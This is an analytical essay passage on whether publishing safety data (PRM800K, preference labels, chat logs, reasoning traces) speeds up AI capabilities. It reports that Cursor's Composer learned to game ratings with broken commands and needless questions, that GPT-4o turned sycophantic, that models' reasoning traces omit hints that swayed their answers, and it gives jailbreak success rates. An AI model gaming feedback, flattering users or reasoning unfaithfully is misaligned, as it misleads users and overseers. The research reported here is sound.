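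The reward model learns to predict the label at the end of each step. To score a whole solution, the team multiplied the predicted probabilities that each step was correct. A ten-step solution scores 0.82 if every step has a 98 per cent predicted chance of being correct. If one of those steps has only a 30 per cent chance, the score drops to 0.25, so a single doubtful step is enough to push a solution down the ranking.

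The team then had GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem and kept the one that the reward model ranked highest. The chosen solutions were correct for 78.2 per cent of the problems. On recent exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions for each, the step-trained model picked a right answer 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for one trained on final answers and 61.3 per cent for taking the most common answer. These scores are low by today's standards. The advantage from step labels grew as the team sampled more solutions, and every extra solution uses compute, so the labels are worth more to a developer with enough compute for 1,000 attempts at each problem than to one with enough for ten.

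Lightman and colleagues called the result a "negative alignment tax", meaning the safer method also performed better. They saw this as good news because companies would adopt the method without being forced. The result also means they could not have released the data for safety work without making it available for capability work.

### What became of PRM800K

Developers of reasoning models used PRM800K. *OpenR* (2024), an open-source toolkit for advanced reasoning, trained its step-judging model on PRM800K and two other datasets. The data let people without OpenAI's staff of labellers build the same kind of tool, and these people wanted to improve reasoning rather than check whether models reason honestly.

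But others soon found ways to do without the human labels. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) argues that hiring experts to label steps is hard to scale, and *MM-PRM* (2025) makes the same criticism of PRM800K. A project called Math-Shepherd had introduced an automatic alternative in 2023, which is to have a model continue from a given step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight continuations from step four succeed but only one of eight from step five does, the solution probably went wrong at step five. This method replaces labellers with computing power, so OpenAI's file is now least useful to the developers with the most compute.

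Some recent methods also avoid that kind of guesswork. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its step labels on Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that any learned judge of steps can be gamed, and uses fixed programmatic checks instead. OpenAI would have lost nothing by keeping PRM800K private, and doing so might have delayed other groups by some months, until Math-Shepherd appeared.

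### Did RLHF speed up commercial AI?

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and, by one estimate, had 100 million users by January. It relied on RLHF, which safety researchers had developed, and some people concerned about AI risk concluded that their own field had set off a race. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano defended his work on the method between 2017 and 2020, without claiming that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. He argued that safety researchers are a small share of the field and are not trying to speed it up, so their side effects on capability should be a small part of the total. He also thought that imitating good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable.

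In the comments on the post, a critic estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as about $10 billion of investment, and attributed most of its success to RLHF. Christiano replied that the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had instead trained the chatbot on examples of good dialogue. They disagreed mainly about this, because the critic thought such examples would have been much harder to produce and would have given OpenAI less control over what the chatbot said, which had been the main problem with earlier chatbots.

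Two OpenAI models allow a rough test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with a reward model, whereas it trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest. Christiano called the difference between them real but modest, and another commenter remembered the older model as quite unimpressive in conversation. Others in the thread pointed out that the models may also have differed in their underlying training data, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. Both methods also used people's ratings of model outputs, so the comparison could show how much reinforcement learning contributed, but not how much the human judgements did, and it is these judgements that a dataset can pass on to others.

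To estimate the harm, Christiano started from the critic's guess that total AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion, which made $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. He thought that such an increase might bring advanced AI forward by a week or two, and that cancelling ChatGPT's release would have delayed it by one to four weeks. The critic thought this money was perhaps three to five times as harmful as average, because more of it would go directly into building general AI. That would turn one or two weeks into three to ten. The critic also worried about an unlikely but much worse outcome, in which ChatGPT had made the race between companies far more intense.

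These figures are little more than guesses, but they show that the two sides were not arguing about decades. Elsewhere in the comments, someone objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it was at best neutral. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters. That is a fair reply, but it applies to the commercial benefits as much as to the safety ones.

*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* argues that safety researchers can matter despite their small number. Perhaps 300,000 people work on AI and only 300 on alignment, but one of the main machine learning conferences in 2022 had only about 50 papers on robustness, the ability to cope with unusual inputs, so one more good paper is a fiftieth of that subfield. A rough guess in the essay is that a safety researcher with advanced AI in mind is one of about ten people working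 on the same thing, because most others are trying to fix present-day products. By this argument, safety researchers speed up the rest of the field most when they are right about what advanced AI will need.

The published data played a much smaller part than the method. OpenAI built ChatGPT with its own labels and would almost certainly have released it on the same day even if Anthropic had never released its comparisons.

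### Safetywashing

Whether work counts as safety research often depends on who did it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for a more objective test. They use the title word to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains, and they tested how easily someone could do this with the benchmarks the field relies on.

The researchers first gave each model a capability score based on its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including exam questions, school maths and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results along which the models differed most. For the 26 chat models in the study, this score accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation in results. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 100 per cent means identical order,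 zero means no relation, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent.

| Benchmark | A high score means that the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | answers questions about long passages | 89% |
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
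| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | gives the kind of answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Human jailbreaks | resists known tricks for getting round its safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the benchmarks mostly tracked general capability. A company could raise its score on TruthfulQA by training a bigger model, and then report that it had made the model more truthful. By the same measure, MT-Bench, which tests for roughly what Anthropic's helpfulness data teaches, tracks general capability as closely as most capability benchmarks do. "Scalable oversight" means supervising AI systems that are better than people at a task. Ren and colleagues also complain that researchers had begun to use the term for work, such as feedback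 on single steps, that mainly improved performance in mathematics.

How researchers score a test can decide which group it falls into. Suppose one model is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time, and another is always 95 per cent confident and right 95 per cent of the time. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy exactly, but the Brier score, a common measure of error, is 0.24 for the first and 0.05 for the second. The score therefore rewards accuracy as well as confidence that matches it, and across chat models it had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy. A measure of the mismatch alone had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent.

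Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability. This is sensible and takes little effort, but the correlation needs careful interpretation. Larger companies spend more on compute and probably also on safety training, so a score could rise with capability even if capability did not cause the rise. Many of the 26 models belong to a few families, such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral, so they are not 26 independent cases. The models are also old now, and the researchers say that the correlations need regular rechecking as training methods change.

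A bigger problem for the argument about open data is that the study measures whether more capable models get better safety scores, while the externality depends on whether the published data makes models more capable. A model that is good at everything will do well on ETHICS, but that doesn't mean training on questions about everyday morality would improve its programming. The correlation shows which safety claims to distrust. Measuring a dataset's externality requires training the same model with and without it and comparing the results on ordinary tasks, which is closer to what Anthropic and OpenAI did with their labels.

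### When a public test becomes training data

PRM800K is also an example of a test becoming training material. MATH came with 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. As the labelling grew, Lightman and colleagues worried that their models would overfit the training problems, so they moved 4,500 test problems into the training set and tested on the remaining 500. They disclosed the change and published the list of problems. But if a model is trained on PRM800K and scored on the original test, nine in ten of the test problems were in its training data. The team also warned that GPT-4 may have seen some MATH problems during pretraining, because people discuss them online.

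Even a developer who never trains on the questions will try to raise a score that customers and journalists compare. Ren and colleagues found that warnings attached to a benchmark do little to prevent this. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a set of questions with clear answers as a check on reading comprehension. Google DeepMind reported results on that set as evidence of safety, although scores on it have a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability.

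Fixed lists of questions seem to become outdated fastest. ANLI, a test of reasoning about text, uses sentences that fooled the best models of the time, but it now has an 81.5 per cent correlation with capability. The GCG program instead generates new attacks by computing strings of characters to break a model's safeguards, and resistance to it had a −28.4 per cent correlation with capability. Publishing a program that generates tests may therefore keep a benchmark useful for longer, but attackers can also use GCG. A safer option is to keep some questions private or use new ones, as OpenAI did when it tested its reward models on exams released after it compiled GPT-4's training data.

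### Open publication or a smaller circle

In the same paper, Bai and colleagues argue against closed safety research. If each company keeps its alignment data to itself, nobody else can repeat its experiments, and safety becomes another way for companies to protect their lead. They wanted companies to keep such data separate from commercial data and share it openly. Closed research would also make every developer pay people for the same judgements, and those that can't afford to may release chatbots that haven't been trained to refuse anything.

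Outside researchers have few other ways to study frontier models. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs, and that only the developers of the top models had full access to them. An academic can't rerun Anthropic's experiment at that scale, but can read the comparisons and notice, for example, that the workers rewarded confident replies that contained broken links.

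Guest and colleagues are more cautious, wanting safeguards to advance faster than capabilities, and they note that some alignment work advances capabilities faster instead. They recommend considering whether to share some dual-use findings only with groups working to reduce risk, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* proposes something similar for interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Researchers in different organisations would share freely among themselves and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. The essay acknowledges that this would slow the research.

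Guest and colleagues also describe a "dangerous valley", in which a safety method makes a system reliable enough for a company to sell but not reliable enough to leave society better off. This is a reason to hesitate before giving every small developer the means to make a chatbot presentable, but it applies equally to large developers, who already have those means.

It is hard to share a safety finding with only a small group, because many of the people best able to use it work for frontier developers. Including them gives the finding to the companies most able to exploit it, but excluding them may keep it from the models that need it most. Anthropic and OpenAI already had the preference labels they produced, so restricting the data would have kept it from academics and start-ups without slowing down either company. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* argues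 that if a result would be bad for others to know, the researcher should mostly not pursue it, because "hoarded secrets drop in value rapidly". The leading companies would have to make that decision before collecting any labels.

Sharing data only with a small group is easier to justify when the worry is misuse by many people, as with a list of working attacks on a model's safeguards. The developer needs the list to fix the model, a few outside testers need it to check the fix, and hardly anyone else has a good use for it until the fix is finished.

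### Which safety data makes models more capable

Bostrom approved of openness about safety techniques as long as it didn't spill over too much into other kinds of openness, and safety datasets differ widely in how much they spill over. Labels that teach a model to do a task well, such as comparisons of helpfulness and judgements of steps in mathematics, have the largest side effects on capabilities. The same is probably true of the reasoning traces that developers now use for this purpose. Releasing such data mostly helps followers catch up, since the leaders have their own or can generate substitutes.

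Data about how a model misbehaves probably has a small externality. Training a model on examples of flattery, social bias or failed refusals may reduce those faults, but there is little reason to expect it to improve the model's coding. Harmlessness labels also belong in this category, although someone could reverse them to train a harmful model. So do tests of dangerous knowledge that contain only short questions and not the methods behind the answers. The danger with this kind of data is that more people could misuse it, but it would do little to widen a leader's advantage.

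Fixed public tests of truthfulness or expert knowledge contain too few questions to teach a model much directly, but developers compete for high scores on them, and the easiest way to raise many of these scores is to build a more capable model.

Anthropic's claim of 2022 is therefore roughly right about capability for its harmlessness data and wrong for its helpfulness data, which it released first.

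## Records of conversations with chatbots

Anthropic and OpenAI paid people to judge their models' answers. A company with a popular chatbot also gets judgements from its users for free. Users rephrase a question when the answer misses the point, complain about mistakes, or take the answer and leave. If the company trains on these records, its chatbot gets better and attracts more users, who produce more records. Economists call this a data feedback loop. A competitor with equally good researchers but few customers has hardly any such records.

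Using Google's search monopoly as a case study, Radsch (2026) argues in *Layered Data Layered Power* that market power increasingly comes from controlling how future data are generated rather than from owning a large collection. If so, publishing an old archive does little to reduce the market power of a company that collects new data every day.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) expresses the loop as an equation. A firm's stock of useful data, *D*, changes at the rate *ηQ* − *μD*, where *Q* is how much people use the model, *η* is how much useful training data each unit of use yields, and *μ* is the rate at which the stock goes out of date. If use stays constant, the stock settles at *ηQ*/*μ*. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a leader has a billion conversations a year, one in a hundred is useful, and *μ* is 0.5 a year. The leader ends up with 20 million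 useful conversations, and a rival with a tenth of the users has 2 million. If the leader gave the rival copies of 18 million, their stocks would be equal that day, but after two years only 37 per cent of the gift's value would remain.

In this model, several competitors can coexist if the loop is weak, but one firm takes the whole market if the loop's strength exceeds a certain threshold. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't establish which side of that threshold real chatbots are on.

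Companies' own terms also limit which conversations they can train on. In late 2025, OpenAI's terms let it train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, and excluded business customers by default. Anthropic had recently begun to train on chats from consumers who allowed it, and also excluded business customers. A company that sells mainly to businesses therefore gets less training data from the same amount of traffic than one that sells mainly to consumers.

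### How strong the loop is

The economist Andrei Hagiu thinks naturally strong feedback loops, in which a product improves through use, are rare. His examples are Google search, Google Maps and Spotify, where use clearly shows what people want and the software learns from it automatically. Conversations with a chatbot can be less reliable feedback, because a user may thank it for a wrong answer.

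Programming assistants are closer to search, because a programmer either keeps or deletes the suggested code. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jai, researchers at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, trained the editor's autocomplete model on users' responses. They report that the new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Cursor later did the same for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks, and could produce a new version every five hours. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, Composer's edits survived 2.28 per cent more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. The model also learned to avoid bad ratings by issuing broken commands and asking needless questions. These are the company's own figures, and the gains for Composer are small for a method that used billions of tokens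 of user data.

Cursor could benefit from its users without pretraining its own model. Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, reports that Cursor's Composer 2.5 started from the same open checkpoint as Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Open weights can therefore help a company that has users but no frontier model, or one that has neither.

In open-ended conversation, user feedback can make a model worse. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI said the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as a reward signal, one of several changes that may together have caused the problem. It said these changes had weakened "the influence of our primary reward signal" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Even with an enormous number of users, OpenAI had to withdraw the update.

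Academics have tested the loop on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort users' follow-up messages by how satisfied the users seemed. In a sample of 10,000 messages, 82 per cent expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17 per cent were negative and 1 per cent were positive. The team extracted 186,000 usable judgements and trained reward models on them without paying anyone to compare answers. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7 per cent on a hard test of picking the better answer, while the best conventional reward model in the comparison scored 62.8 per cent. On another standard test, it scored 86 per cent and the best competing model scored 95 per cent.

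The team also compared two training sets of equal size, one drawn from ten times as many people as the other. The set with more people produced better reward models, which suggests that a large user base has value beyond the number of messages it generates. However, these results came from a free dataset, so a competitor may not need hundreds of millions of users to get much of the benefit.

The feedback was least reliable on safety. Users often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such complaints. Without these corrections in its training data, the smaller reward model's score for recognising good refusals fell from 90.4 per cent to 28.5 per cent. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that people also tend to praise a chatbot for answering when it should have refused. They also trained a model on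 the content of users' complaints, which helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. To use its logs, a company therefore needs another complementary input, people who can filter them.

The market gives some reason to doubt that the loop is strong. Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contested Ground* that loops like those in search "seem to be largely absent" from generative AI. They point out that, despite ChatGPT's early lead in users, many models had matched or passed GPT-4 on a standard exam benchmark by autumn 2024. DeepSeek, a little-known start-up, then released a competitive model. The researchers acknowledge that training on user feedback could revive the loop. Three of the four have advised technology companies on competition cases, including Microsoft on its partnership with OpenAI, and the fourth joined an Anthropic advisory council after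 the research.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found frequent turnover among the leading models in records from two services that sell access to many models. Software developers buy from these services and can often switch models by changing a line of code. But consumers who have years of chats in one product may be slower to leave.

*Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) argues that a chatbot company gains only a marginal advantage from having more users, because its model learns mainly from public information. That argument has weakened as companies rely more on post-training. Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* points to thriving markets for training data, but the largest chatbot companies do not sell their logs there.

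The loop seems real where software can test whether an answer worked, and weaker in general conversation. So far it has not stopped well-funded competitors from catching up.

### LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat

Outsiders who study how people use chatbots have mostly relied on two collections of conversations. Researchers built both by offering a free chatbot and asking users for their conversations in return.

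| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 |
| Internet (IP) addresses | 210,479 | 204,736 |
| Period | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to May 2024 |
| Models | 25, open and closed | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Consent | Terms of use | Agreement, then a pop-up about publication |

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presents conversations collected from a demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot, and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The researchers tried to remove every conversation that contained personal information, but they kept unsafe conversations for safety research. They labelled each message with the output of OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful text. The tool flagged at least one message in about 5 per cent of conversations. The researchers wrote that commercial vendors had far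 more data but often withheld it because of competition.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the conversations in *WildChat* by putting two chatbots on Hugging Face and paying OpenAI for the answers. The GPT-4 service was offline from July to October 2023 because of its cost. Software removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers from the text. The team published each user's country and state, and replaced each IP address with a code that stays the same across conversations.

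The users recorded in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat are not typical. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), which studies hostility in LMSYS-Chat-1M, notes that adversarial and explicit prompts are unusually common in that dataset because its users were probing and comparing models. WildChat's users came largely from technical communities, and some may have chosen its chatbot because they didn't have to register.

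Both collections are also tiny compared with ChatGPT's traffic. OpenAI said in July 2025 that people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day, and the number in 2026 is probably higher. The two datasets together contain about 4.7 million exchanges, less than three minutes of traffic at the July 2025 rate. A later version of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes, leaves out everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid large spikes of apparently automated activity. The researchers could not publish their logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, so they repeated the analysis on WildChat.

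### What outsiders learned from the conversations

Zheng and colleagues used flagged messages to train a small Vicuna model as a moderator. They tested it on 110 messages, most of them toxic, that an earlier version of OpenAI's tool had missed. The training raised its score from 0.35 to 0.65 out of 1, close to GPT-4's 0.71. So a small group could run its own safety filter without sending users' messages to another company.

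They also built a test from 50 jailbreak conversations, in which users try to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The attempts succeeded 34 per cent of the time against GPT-4, 16 per cent against Meta's Llama 2 chatbot and 74 per cent against Alpaca, an open model without safety training. The moderation tool counted the successes, so these figures leave out any harmful answers it missed.

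In WildChat, Zhao and colleagues found that many users had copied jailbreaks word for word from the internet. One well-known prompt appeared 2,337 times and worked about 16 per cent of the time, while a less common one worked 71 per cent of the time. At least one of two moderation tools flagged 10.5 per cent of users' messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content, but both flagged only 3.7 per cent. The share of toxic answers dropped sharply after OpenAI updated its models in June 2023, a change outsiders could see only because someone had kept the conversations.

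Other researchers have used the data to study ordinary use. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) searches 100,000 WildChat conversations, excluding explicit and adversarial ones, for failures that go unnoticed. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examines how people form habits when talking to chatbots. *WildVis* (2024) describes a free search tool for both collections that saves researchers from processing a million conversations themselves.

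Developers can also use the same conversations to train better chatbots. Zhao and colleagues used four GPUs to train a small Llama 2 model on part of WildChat, and the model scored 6.35 out of 10 on a test of conversation. Meta's own chatbot of the same size scored 6.26, and GPT-4 scored 8.99. Zheng and colleagues got better results by training on conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models than on popular answers by open models, so part of the benefit came from distillation.

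### Summaries, interviews and privacy

Companies mostly publish summaries of their logs. Anthropic regularly releases data from its Economic Index, which draws on anonymised Claude conversations to show how people use AI in different places and kinds of work. Economists can use these figures to track how AI spreads through occupations. The figures don't include the conversations themselves, so economists can't check how Anthropic classified them and competitors can't use them to train a chatbot.

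In December 2025 Anthropic published much more detailed records, the transcripts of interviews in which an AI asked 1,250 professionals about their use of AI, with some details removed. Anthropic reports that it also used an AI tool to find common themes in the transcripts. The professionals included 125 scientists, whom the interviewer asked to describe a recent research project.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found 24 scientists who seemed to be discussing published work in their interviews. Using widely available language models with web search, she matched six of them to publications. Some were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents. Several interviewees had criticised colleagues or admitted doubting their own skills, so identification could harm them.

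Li told Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the data down and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to publication of the raw transcripts, and that its redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. However, the interviewer had told participants in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. A reasonable person could take that as a promise of anonymity, which weakens Anthropic's defence.

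In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) later identified more of the interviewees, as well as users of the discussion site Hacker News. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) examined all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches that held up when checked, or 3.4 per cent. Nobody outside Anthropic has the true identities, so the real rate could be higher or lower. At 3.4 per cent, a million conversations from different people would expose about 34,000 of them, though an ordinary chat may reveal less than an interview about someone's work.

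To measure defences, Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public profiles. They took a sample of interviews that models could identify and masked the names of people, places and organisations. At least one model still identified 85 per cent of the sample. People with public profiles are easier to find than most, but the result shows that masking does little to protect someone whose story is distinctive. Instructing models to respect privacy reduced correct identifications from 75 to 22 per cent. Publishers can't rely on this instruction, because anyone can run an open-weight model without it.

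Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their precautions made it "not feasible to trace any conversation back to an individual user". That claim can no longer be relied on, because WildChat's codes let researchers link conversations that probably came from the same person, and details that are harmless in one conversation may identify someone when combined with details from others. The risk also grows after publication, as models improve and people put more about themselves online.

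### Whether to share more

Publishing conversation logs would probably reduce concentration more reliably than publishing web text. The leading developer already has its own logs, its competitors have no other way to get them, and fine-tuning on them takes little compute. Among these competitors, well-funded companies with good models but few users would gain the most. However, a single release would soon go out of date. Liu and colleagues had to use conversations from old models because no logs of newer ones were available.

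A continuing release of full conversations would help competition the most, but it is also the option that privacy most clearly rules out. Deleting names isn't enough to keep people anonymous, and deleting every distinctive detail would make the conversations much less useful. People can still volunteer their conversations, as WildChat's users did, but they would need to be told that others may be able to identify them. Companies could also publish more summaries of misuse and failures, and let selected researchers study the conversations behind them.

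Hagiu raises the possibility of giving logs to competitors. One way to do this with consent is to let users move their own histories to another chatbot. That would make switching easier, and the new company could train on the history with the user's permission. However, users also write about their families and colleagues, who have not consented.

A regulator worried about the loop could instead restrict what the leading company may learn from its users, for example by letting it learn only from those who opt in. This would narrow the gap without exposing anyone's conversations, but it would make it harder for the company to find and fix its model's failures.

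## Model outputs and reasoning traces used to train rivals

A company can keep its conversation logs private, but its customers can still save the answers they get. Enough saved answers make a training set for distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the answers of a "teacher" model. Zheng and colleagues did this on a small scale with the conversations they had collected. By September 2026 Anthropic was accusing Chinese companies of doing it with well over a hundred million exchanges.

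### How a student learns from a teacher

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named the method distillation in 2015. They trained a student model on a teacher model's probabilities as well as its final choice. Suppose a teacher completing a sentence gives "doctor" a probability of 0.6, "nurse" 0.3 and "lawyer" 0.1. Someone who sees only "doctor" can't tell that "nurse" was a reasonable alternative. Training reduces −Σ *q*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, where *q*ᵢ is the teacher's probability for word *i* and *p*ᵢ is the student's. This sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

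A rival usually gets only the text of the teacher model's answers. It collects questions, has the teacher answer them, discards the bad answers and trains its own model, the student, to predict the rest one token at a time, much as in pretraining. The error on each token is the negative natural log of the probability the student gave it, which is about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9.

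*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that developers use stronger models to write answers for a student model to learn from, and also to write practice tasks, clean training data and grade the student's attempts. Almost any model can check a sum, but it takes a very good one to judge whether a program still has all its features after being translated into another programming language.

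Reasoning traces are especially valuable because most published text leaves out the reasoning behind its results. A textbook prints the finished proof without the two approaches that failed first or the sign error the writer caught along the way. A reasoning model writes much of this down. A student model trained only on the answer "x = 7" learns from a few tokens, but a trace gives it thousands, each showing what to do next from a particular point in the problem. Unlike PRM800K's labels, which mark whether a step is right, a trace supplies the step itself.

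The student model could instead look for solutions by trial and error, as in reinforcement learning. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, its developer pays for about 1,000 attempts to get one success. A teacher model that usually solves the problem provides a worked solution in one or two attempts.

### R1's students, s1 and OpenThoughts

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and six smaller models distilled from it. To make the smaller models, DeepSeek fine-tuned four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models on about 800,000 samples it had collected, without reinforcement learning. Roughly 600,000 of the samples were reasoning problems, and the rest covered writing, factual questions and similar tasks.

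The 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. R1 solved 79.8 per cent and OpenAI's o1-mini 63.6. DeepSeek also trained the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning instead of the samples, for more than 10,000 steps, and that version solved only 47 per cent.

CNAS quotes an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the samples came to 6.4 billion tokens, or about 8,000 each. Alibaba had pretrained the Qwen model on 18 trillion tokens, about 2,800 times as many. By the 6*ND* formula, and at the chip prices used earlier for public corpora, training a 32-billion-parameter model on the samples for one pass costs about $1,700, while pretraining it costs nearly $5 million. Another 6.4 billion tokens of ordinary web text would have made the pretraining corpus 0.04 per cent larger and probably made no noticeable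 difference to the model.

Niklas Muennighoff, Zitong Yang and colleagues (2025) used far less data in *s1*. They gathered 59,000 questions and chose 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written. A Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, generated the reasoning traces. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the questions and traces for 26 minutes on 16 chips, which costs about $14 at the same prices.

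The Qwen model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 before training and 15 after. It solved 17 when the word "Wait" was added whenever it would have stopped, which made it reason for longer. A model trained on 1,000 randomly chosen questions solved 11, and one trained on all 59,000 solved 16. Most of the benefit therefore came from a small, well-chosen set, although a difference of one problem in 30 means very little.

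*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public study of how to make reasoning data for training models. The team ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments and published 1.2 million examples with traces from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on these examples solved 53 per cent of the 2025 AIME problems, about 15 percentage points more than DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek's R1, even though R1 scored higher on the tests. Collecting several answers to each question helped, but removing wrong ones made little difference, which fits the K2 Horizon team's decision to leave most of its synthetic answers unchecked.

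DeepSeek kept its 800,000 training samples private, but it published R1's weights under a licence that lets anyone distil from them. The s1 and OpenThoughts teams published their data. A university group could therefore get both the reasoning traces and the base model for free.

### How much the student already knew

All three projects started from Qwen models that were good at mathematics before they were trained on reasoning traces. The s1 team's model already solved 84 per cent of a 500-problem sample of the MATH test. DeepSeek's results show even more clearly how much the starting model matters, because it trained every student model on the same 800,000 samples. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems, well under half the score of the 32-billion-parameter one. The 2024 problems were online before Alibaba released these Qwen models, so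 memorisation may account for part of the scores. OpenThoughts' result on the 2025 problems is less likely to reflect memorisation.

Imitation had looked much less impressive two years earlier. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. People rated the results highly, but the student models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's confident style and were little better at facts or programming. The later student models had stronger base models and learned from worked solutions, and researchers tested them on problems with definite answers. Their results don't show that a thousand traces would also teach a model medicine.

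The evidence from 2026 is less direct. CNAS notes that Chinese models come close to American ones on programming tests but do worse on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could explain this pattern if it passes on some skills better than others, but the pattern could also arise if Chinese companies focused on the skills that sell. Separating the two explanations would require training a frontier model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars per run.

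A student model's developer also needs computing power. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from a body that leading AI companies set up, says that the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer obtains and how much compute the developer has to train on them. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* uses this point to argue for chip export controls. The arithmetic above suggests that fine-tuning takes relatively little compute. Pretraining a base model worth fine-tuning takes much more, as does the reinforcement learning that can follow, so chip controls would mainly affect those two stages.

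### Why companies hide their models' reasoning

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and withheld the full trace. It gave competitive advantage as one reason and safety as another. OpenAI wanted to monitor the traces for signs of deception, and it thought they would accurately reflect the model's reasoning only if it did not train the model to make them presentable. Without that training, the traces might contain things it did not want users to see.

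Google and Anthropic showed fuller traces at first and moved to summaries in 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) presented summarising as a defence that makes stolen transcripts less useful for training another model. The large American companies' terms of use also forbid customers from building competing models with the outputs.

A summary of a reasoning trace can hide what a safety researcher wants to know. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave models test questions with a hint at the answer, then checked the traces for the hint whenever it had changed a model's answer. In those cases, the hint appeared in 25 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39 per cent of R1's. Anyone with enough hardware can repeat the test on R1. Outsiders who see only a summary that doesn't mention the hint can't tell whether it was also missing from the full trace.

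Some defences against distillation could damage research further. The joint NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) recommends that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A researcher who sends a model thousands of similar questions to measure a fault can look much like someone collecting training data. If the company mistakes the researcher for a distiller, the researcher will unknowingly publish measurements of altered answers that ordinary customers don't get. Konwinski's objection to Anthropic's withdrawn policy of silently degrading answers also applies here.

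Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. Hiding traces inconveniences ordinary customers relatively little, which may be why all three companies do it. It is only a partial defence, because rivals can still train on the final answers or use the model to grade their own student model's outputs.

### The accusations of 2026

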